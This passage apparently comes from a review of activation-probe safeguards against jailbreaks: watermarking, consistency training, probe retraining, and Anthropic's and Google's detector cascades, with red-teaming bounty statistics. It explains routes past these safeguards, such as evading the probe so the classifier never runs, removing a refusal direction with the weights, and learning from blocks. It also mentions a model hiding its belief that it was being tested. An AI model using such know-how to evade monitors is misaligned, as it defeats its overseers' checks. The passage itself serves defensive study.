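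Aremu and colleagues also let the attacker practise on four keys at once. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts got harmful replies that evaded all four. Of those 16, 6 also evaded a fifth key, about the same share as after practising on one key. The researchers suspect that some replies produce a weak watermark under any key. If so, prompts that had evaded four keys should have evaded the fifth more often than prompts that had evaded only one, but with 16 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the evasion rate (18% to 61%) is too wide to tell.

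Secrecy helps only while the attacker can't see the detector's decisions. If the service blocks flagged replies, every block gives the attacker some information about the secret direction. Aremu and colleagues did not test attackers with this feedback. Flagging replies silently avoids this problem but lets them through. Someone who stole the fine-tuned weights could probably estimate the direction too, because harmful and harmless replies now differ along it.

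Fine-tuning took about four hours on one graphics processor, and checking a reply adds almost no computation. The model's scores fell by 2.2 points on a coding test and 1.7 on a mathematics test, and by less on most others. A provider that already uses other probes may also have to refit them. Duan found in *Benchmarking and Predicting Activation-Monitor Staleness* that fine-tuning often made existing probes unreliable, but compressing a model's weights mostly did not.

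A provider can also give each rule its own secret direction and see which one a reply points towards. Aremu and colleagues tested this by teaching a model the secrets of 20 invented people. When the model revealed a secret, the detector identified whose it was 80% of the time. It also caught 80% of disclosures at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Recognising a particular memorised fact is probably much easier than recognising harm in general, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would detect misuse.

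### Training the model to see through a disguise

Activation consistency training changes the model instead of adding a detector. It trains the model to refuse a disguised request whenever it would refuse the plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) introduced the method. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) tested it on five models that reason step by step before answering.

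Training uses pairs of prompts: a plain harmful request $x$ and a disguised version $x'$. The two usually end with the same few formatting tokens, typically about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The original model reads $x$, and the method stores its activations at those tokens. Training then adjusts a copy of the model so that $x'$ produces the same activations there:

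$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \big\lVert h^{\text{new}}_{\ell,t}(x') - h^{\text{old}}_{\ell,t}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

The sum covers every layer $\ell$ and every shared formatting token $t$. A similar term for harmless prompts discourages other changes. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at one of the shared tokens largely reflect the plan to refuse. The method in effect copies that plan from the plain request to the disguised one, so it can't help with requests the model answers even when they are plain.

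Shah and colleagues used about 100 harmful pairs and 100 harmless prompts per model. They compared the method with training on replies, which teaches the model to answer the disguised request with the reasoning and reply that the original model gave to the plain request.

They then trained a separate attacker, a language model with 7 billion parameters, against each defended model. Each attacker was trained on 15 harmful requests and rewarded according to how fully the target complied. In the test, it had 40 attempts at each new request, and one harmful answer counted as a success. The last two columns show how many percentage points each defence took off scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

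| Model | Success with no defence | Success after activation training | Success after reply training | MMLU loss, activation training | MMLU loss, reply training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% | 5.8 | 2.4 |

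Activation training protected four of the five models better than training on replies did, but it reduced accuracy more on all five. On the fifth model, GPT-OSS-20B, the two methods protected equally well, and training on replies reduced accuracy by less than a third as much.

The attackers may not have been very strong. On GPT-OSS-20B, a fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded against activation training 4.5% of the time, more often than the adaptive attacker did with 40 attempts. The difference could be due to chance, but an attacker that learns from rewards also learns little when nearly every attempt fails.

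The defence was much less effective against prompt injections. On Qwen3-8B, fixed injections from one benchmark worked only 0.7% of the time after activation training. An adaptive attacker succeeded on 59.3% of examples, though part of the increase comes from having eight attempts at each. Across the five models, the adaptive attacker's success rate ranged from 37% to 96%.

To investigate why the method works against jailbreaks, Shah and colleagues also replaced a defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that concluded it should comply. After activation training, every model still refused at least 98% of the time, while most models trained on replies followed the harmful reasoning. This suggests that activation training settles the refusal before the model starts to reason.

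The refusal also depends heavily on one direction in the activations, at least in the two Qwen models. Subtracting that direction from the defended Qwen3-8B lowered its refusal rate on jailbreaks from about 95% to 1%. Someone with the weights could therefore remove the defence. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers who use the weights to optimise their prompts, and they acknowledge that such attacks might succeed.

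MMLU also doesn't measure how often the defended models refuse legitimate requests. One training pair contains a request about explosives and the same request disguised as a chemistry professor's question about laboratory safety. Training a model to ignore that framing may make it less helpful to real chemistry professors.

Activation training could make disguised requests easier for a probe to detect, because their activations should be more like those of plain requests. Shah and colleagues did not test this, and the provider would have to refit the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* offers some related evidence. Training models against a harm probe that researchers kept updating made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, even though the training included no jailbreaks.

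### Retraining after a new attack appears

A provider can also accept that some attacks will get through, and retrain the detector on each new one. This leaves the language model unchanged, and fitting a new probe takes little computation. A text classifier may need only one example of each attack. *Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with Few Examples* reported that fine-tuning on a single example of each cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of new variations by a factor of about 15.

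Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied the same question for activation probes. They trained probes to detect spam emails or dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negative examples or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

Extra negative examples helped most when positive ones were scarce. With 1 to 10 positive examples, they raised average recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty. These averages cover the five best kinds of probe, so a developer who had to choose a probe in advance might do worse. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain for spam shrank to 1.5 points. Providers have plenty of harmless conversations to use as negative examples, so this improvement is easy to make.

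A moderate number of synthetic examples also helped. When a language model wrote enough new spam to double the number of positive examples, recall rose by about 10 points, roughly as much as it did when the number of real ones was doubled. Performance fell when the language model wrote 10 or 20 times as many examples, apparently because the probes learned its style. Larger models usually needed fewer positive examples.

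The study doesn't cover adversarial shifts, because nobody wrote the spam or the dishonest answers to evade a probe. Neither task involved harmful requests. The only test on a different kind of data used text-message spam and was inconclusive. With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negative examples raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points. The results suggest that a few examples can be enough to learn a fixed target, but they don't show that a few are enough when an attacker changes the target.

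A provider also needs new attacks to test the retrained probe. If the probe catches all 10 attacks in a random sample, its true recall could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If the sample has 30 attacks and the probe catches them all, the lower limit rises to about 90%.

In practice, companies may use more than a handful of examples. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a text classifier that the security company Sangfor updates with at least 30 examples of each new jailbreak technique. Sangfor's staff collect the examples from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. A language model then applies each technique to many other requests to create more training data.

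The provider has to notice a new attack before retraining against it, and a successful evasion raises no flag. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tested whether a system could recognise jailbreaks from sources missing from its training data. Of eleven attack methods, those most like a known source were the hardest to recognise as new. An attacker who makes small changes to a familiar jailbreak might therefore go unnoticed for longer than one who invents something unusual.

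Automatic retraining can work well when attacks change gradually. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) followed a detector for ten months while it repeatedly retrained on its own predictions. The detector used human labels only from the first month, but had a recall of 99.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The study did not test activation probes, and its attacks had appeared over time rather than being optimised against the detector. A detector that learns from its own predictions could also learn to treat the attacks it misses as harmless.

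### Attacker strength, false alarms and cost

The studies assumed very different attackers and counted different things as success.

| Defence | Attacker tested | Main result | False alarms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from several segments | None aware of the probe | 35.55% gain in recall on biology | Measured at 1%; still common in technical conversations | A small new probe |
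| Activation watermarking | Knows the method but not the key, and can't see flags | 37% missed under adaptive attack, 68% under the best attack tested | Measured at 1% | Fine-tuning; up to 2.2 points on capability tests |
| Activation consistency training | Trained on the defended model's replies, without its weights | 0% to 33% of harmful requests succeed | No flags; needless refusals not measured | Fine-tuning; 2.7 to 7.9 points on MMLU |
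| Retraining from few examples | None | Up to 9.3 points more recall from extra negative examples | Measured at 1% | New examples and repeated fitting |

The jailbreak test of consistency training was the most demanding, because the attacker practised on the defended model itself and had 40 attempts at each request. In the watermark test, the attacker could practise only on a stand-in model. Derya and Sunar tested their own activation detector more strictly than either, using an attacker with complete knowledge of the system. That attacker succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

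The success rates for watermarking and consistency training aren't directly comparable. The watermark's 68% is the chance that one harmful reply goes unflagged. If an attacker needs five harmful answers and the misses are independent, all five escape detection only about 15% of the time. A detector that misses most harmful replies can still expose many attackers if the service acts on a single flag. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, acting on every flag would also punish many innocent users. None of the studies of the three detection methods reports recall under adaptive attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which Cunningham and colleagues used in most of their comparisons.

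The defences also differ in which users they affect. A new or retrained probe leaves the model's answers unchanged, so harmless users notice it only when it raises a false alarm. Watermarking and consistency training change the model for everyone. A provider might accept a loss of one or two points, but a loss of nearly eight would be hard to justify when most users never ask for anything harmful.

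## Activation detectors inside layered safeguards

A provider can use a probe as the first stage of a cascade instead of letting it decide alone what to refuse. The probe screens every exchange using little computation and passes suspicious ones to a detector that uses more. It only has to flag exchanges that might be harmful, and most of its false alarms lead to some extra computation instead of a refusal. Anthropic and Google have both built cascades around activation probes, and Anthropic has also paid people to attack the whole system.

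### Anthropic's probe and text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues built their cascade to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations from every layer at each token, and a running average smooths its scores. If the smoothed score $p$ exceeds a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange and gives its own score $c$. The final score is

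$$z = 0.55\,p + 0.45\,c,$$

and the system refuses if $z$ is too high. Anthropic ran the cascade on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored conversations without acting on the result. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

Smoothing the probe's scores reduced the number of jailbreaks it missed, and so did giving the highest scores the most weight in training. Using both methods, which were described earlier, worked best. Averaging scores over about 16 tokens worked better than averaging over far fewer or far more. A loss based on the highest score so far did worse, perhaps because it passes a training signal to only one token at a time.

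Roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the probe in a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from people trying to jailbreak a model. Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two text classifiers, with all three set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either classifier. A cascade suits a detector with this weakness because the text classifier can clear a chemist's harmless question after the probe flags it.

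The cascade saves compute mainly because the probe uses so little. An earlier version used a small text classifier as its first stage, which took about 77% of the system's compute and escalated about 10% of traffic. Replacing that classifier with a probe leaves 23% of the compute, and escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% leaves 55% of that, or about 13% of the original. This matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the remaining compute is roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the company's first classifiers.

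### Why different detectors work well together

Combining the probe with the text classifier also improves accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues used each detector to score stored jailbreak attempts. The probe's ranking of the attempts agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's let through far fewer attacks than either detector alone. Averaging the two text classifiers' scores helped only modestly and used more compute.

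Simple statistics explain why agreement matters. Suppose two detectors are equally good, and each gives harmful exchanges an average score $d$ standard deviations above that of harmless ones. If the random variation in their scores has correlation $\rho$, their average separates the two groups by

$$d\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}.$$

A second detector helps most when it makes mistakes on different cases from the first. With $d = 3$ and bell-shaped scores, one detector has a recall of 46% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Adding a second raises recall to only 50% if the correlation between the two is 0.9, but to 65% if it is 0.5 and 78% if it is 0.2.

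The probe and the Haiku text classifier probably differ because the probe uses Sonnet's own processing of the conversation, while the classifier has to interpret the text itself. Both learned from the same kind of training examples, and the probe's labels were scores from another text classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair of detectors using the same jailbreaks they report results on, which makes the combinations look a little better than they are. The effect is probably small for the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights worked nearly as well. Each detector's influence depends on how widely its scores vary as well as on its weight, so the final weights of 0.55 and 0.45 don't mean that the probe has slightly more influence.

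### Two ways past the cascade

An attacker can succeed by evading the probe alone, because the text classifier never reads an attack whose probe score stays below the escalation threshold. An attack that the probe escalates still gets through if the weighted average stays below the refusal threshold.

In an invented example, the escalation threshold is −1 and the refusal threshold is +2:

| Probe score | Classifier score | Final score | Result |
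|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.8 | Refused |
| 4 | −1 | 1.75 | Allowed |
| −1.5 | 5 (if it had run) | None | Allowed |

In the first row, the classifier catches an attack that the probe was unsure about. In the second, the classifier's mistake outweighs a high score from the probe. In the third, the attack succeeds just by fooling the probe.

The low escalation threshold makes the third route harder. The probe escalates about 110 times as much traffic as the system refuses, so an attack that would evade a probe acting alone may still score high enough to reach the classifier. The attacker also has to keep the score down throughout the reply, since the probe runs while the model is writing. Still, an attacker who could lower the probe's score as far as the white-box attacks described earlier did would bypass the classifier.

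Anthropic argues that attackers will find internal representations much harder to manipulate than the model's final output. This may be true of customers who can only send prompts, but the attacks that cut probes' recall to zero show that it isn't true of attackers who have the weights. The ranking comparison shows that existing jailbreaks often evade one detector but not the other. Because nobody had designed those jailbreaks to evade both, the comparison doesn't establish that Anthropic's claim holds for customers.

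### How hard people tried to break it

Anthropic tested the complete system by offering rewards of up to $35,000 for jailbreaks. Testers could send prompts to the defended model through its API, and they received example questions with grading criteria. Cunningham and colleagues do not mention any access to the probe's scores, the activations or the weights, so the test covers roughly what a determined customer could do.

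Over an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, again meaning an attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight. The table compares this result with those of three earlier systems. Its intervals are exact 95% Poisson intervals, which allow for chance when counting rare events.

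| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts (95% interval) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1 to 32) | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (3 to 21) | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% |

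The cascade with a probe has the lowest rate, but its interval overlaps all the others. If it were as easy to break as the oldest system, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. To bring the top of the interval below the oldest system's rate, the testers would have needed about 300,000 attempts with only one vulnerability found.

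The evidence that the probe improved on the previous cascade is weaker still. At the rate found for that cascade, 198,000 attempts would turn up at most one vulnerability about half the time. The results are therefore just as consistent with an equally robust system that costs an eighth as much as they are with a more robust one. A provider could still reasonably want the equally robust system for its lower cost.

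Even these intervals may be too narrow. The Poisson calculation treats attempts as independent, but testers build on their earlier attempts, and one good idea can produce several vulnerabilities. The testers averaged about one attempt every 30 seconds, so many attempts were probably small variations on others.

The conditions also changed between tests. The four systems guarded three different models. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on only some of them. Lower rewards could have reduced the number of partial attacks submitted, while the example questions and grading criteria should have made testers more effective. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

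Cunningham and colleagues also note that the single vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery against any other system. This is weak evidence that the system is harder to break, because the quickest of thirteen discoveries will usually be faster than a single one even if the systems are equally secure. The five vulnerabilities in the previous cascade took an average of 33 hours to find.

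Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the previous cascade either, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. So when the programme's participants find no universal jailbreak, that doesn't mean a well-equipped attacker couldn't find one.

Anthropic compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for its first published system, a reduction of 87%. But its later implementation of that first design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the two systems tested between that implementation and the new system refused less than the new one. In this comparison, the probe's main advantage is that it is cheaper to run, and its refusal rate is merely acceptable.

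### Google's cascade on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues combined their probe for cyberattack requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade allows a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and otherwise sends it to Flash to classify.

Anthropic's system runs a second check before every refusal, whereas Google's relies on the probe alone when its score is very high. Google's approach saves some computation on obvious attacks, but it prevents Flash from correcting the probe's highest-scoring false alarms. This could matter on real traffic because genuine attacks are so rare.

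Deferring about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The paper also reports that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. These figures probably describe different threshold settings, since sending 8% of average-length cases to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending every case.

Past a certain point, deferring more cases to Flash increased the error, because Flash can replace the probe's correct answers with wrong ones. Pairing the probe with Flash also worked better than pairing it with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the comparison ignored the cost of Pro's reasoning.

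The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error bars are wide and overlap for most points on the cost curve. The error measure also weights false alarms on ordinary traffic heavily, so a cascade could score well mainly by raising few of them.

How well the system stops adaptive attacks depends largely on how many of them fall between the two thresholds, because Flash reads only the requests about which the probe is unsure. When attacks were rewritten as stories, Flash missed about half as many as the probe did, so it could in principle catch many that the probe would miss. But Flash never reads a story that makes the probe confident the request is harmless.

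Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and suggest using them alongside measures aimed at users, such as action on their accounts. Their cascade also reads only the user's input, so unlike Anthropic's, it cannot detect an attack after the model starts to reply.

### Safeguards on later Claude models

Since that research, Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), with safeguards that pass flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that the company deliberately set the safeguards to catch some harmless requests. Mythos 5, which is available to a small group of approved organisations, is the same model with some safeguards lifted.

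Falling back to a weaker model makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. A provider can then set a lower threshold, which makes it harder for an attack to go unnoticed. The rate for Fable 5 may be up to 100 times the 0.05% in the earlier trial, although the two aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and Fable's safeguards also cover cybersecurity.

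The fallback also limits what an attacker gains from a flagged request. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports that the cybersecurity classifiers detected the test tasks so effectively that Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8. These were ordinary capability tests with undisguised tasks. But a user who notices the switch learns that the safeguard has reacted, and silent flagging would not give an attacker that feedback.

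False alarms were still a serious problem. In August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The company expected the largest improvement on everyday questions, such as those about lab results or symptoms. If nearly all the eliminated fallbacks had been triggered by harmless requests, at least four out of five biology alarms had been false.

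Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, explains that the cybersecurity classifiers will keep blocking some harmless or borderline requests because the model is more capable. They raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the November release keeps the same division, in which Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards, while organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

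These reports describe whole systems and don't isolate what an activation detector contributes, but they are useful evidence of how layered safeguards perform under serious attack. One jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This is a static result for one known technique, and an attacker would now try something else.

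Automated attackers may find those alternatives quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on a system that searches for jailbreaks by itself. The company compared it with participants in its reward programmes between April and September, using the same eight questions and three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons. The automated system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the reward programmes had run for weeks or months.

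This result compares the automated system with people, so it doesn't show how often the system's attacks fully succeeded. But if software can outdo the best human submission in two days, the earlier 1,736 hours of human effort were a weaker test than they seemed in January. The company defending the model also benefits, because it can now test each new classifier in days and use the attacks it finds as training data.

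### Layers outside the classifier

Providers use other layers besides real-time classifiers. The contents of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also list offline monitoring, access controls and a reward programme for people who report jailbreaks. Offline monitoring can be slower and more thorough because nobody is waiting for a reply, and it can connect evidence from several conversations. Access controls limit who may use a model with fewer restrictions.

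A detector also has to be running to help, however accurate it is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges in that period.

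Cunningham and colleagues found a similar problem on a smaller scale while developing their system: bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks. They recommend testing the system end to end. Tests that run a detector on stored activations would miss such failures, even if the attacks were realistic.

### Monitors that turn activations into text

A linear probe tests for one property, which its developer chooses in advance. Anthropic's interpretability team has developed tools that instead describe activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one such tool, which consists of two copies of a language model trained together. The first copy takes an activation $h$ and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct $h$ from the description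 alone. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to the original.

The description therefore has to carry information about the activation, but the training objective doesn't require it to be accurate or even readable. The researchers found that the descriptions did become more informative during training on three Claude models. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A probe could have found this only if someone had thought to train one for it.

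The method has two disadvantages as a first check on every conversation. Writing even a short description means running a copy of the monitored model for many tokens, whereas a probe needs only a few hundred thousand operations. The training objective might also let the description omit evidence of harm that makes up only a little of the activation, since leaving it out would barely affect the reconstruction. Both problems suggest using the method late in a cascade, on conversations that a detector needing less compute has already flagged.

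Lindsey (December 2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Those monitors are mainly meant to catch misbehaviour by the model itself. Lindsey explains that this has become more urgent because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads only text therefore has less evidence. The argument is weaker for misuse by customers, because a text classifier can still read the request and the reply, though it may fail to interpret them if the customer has disguised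 both.
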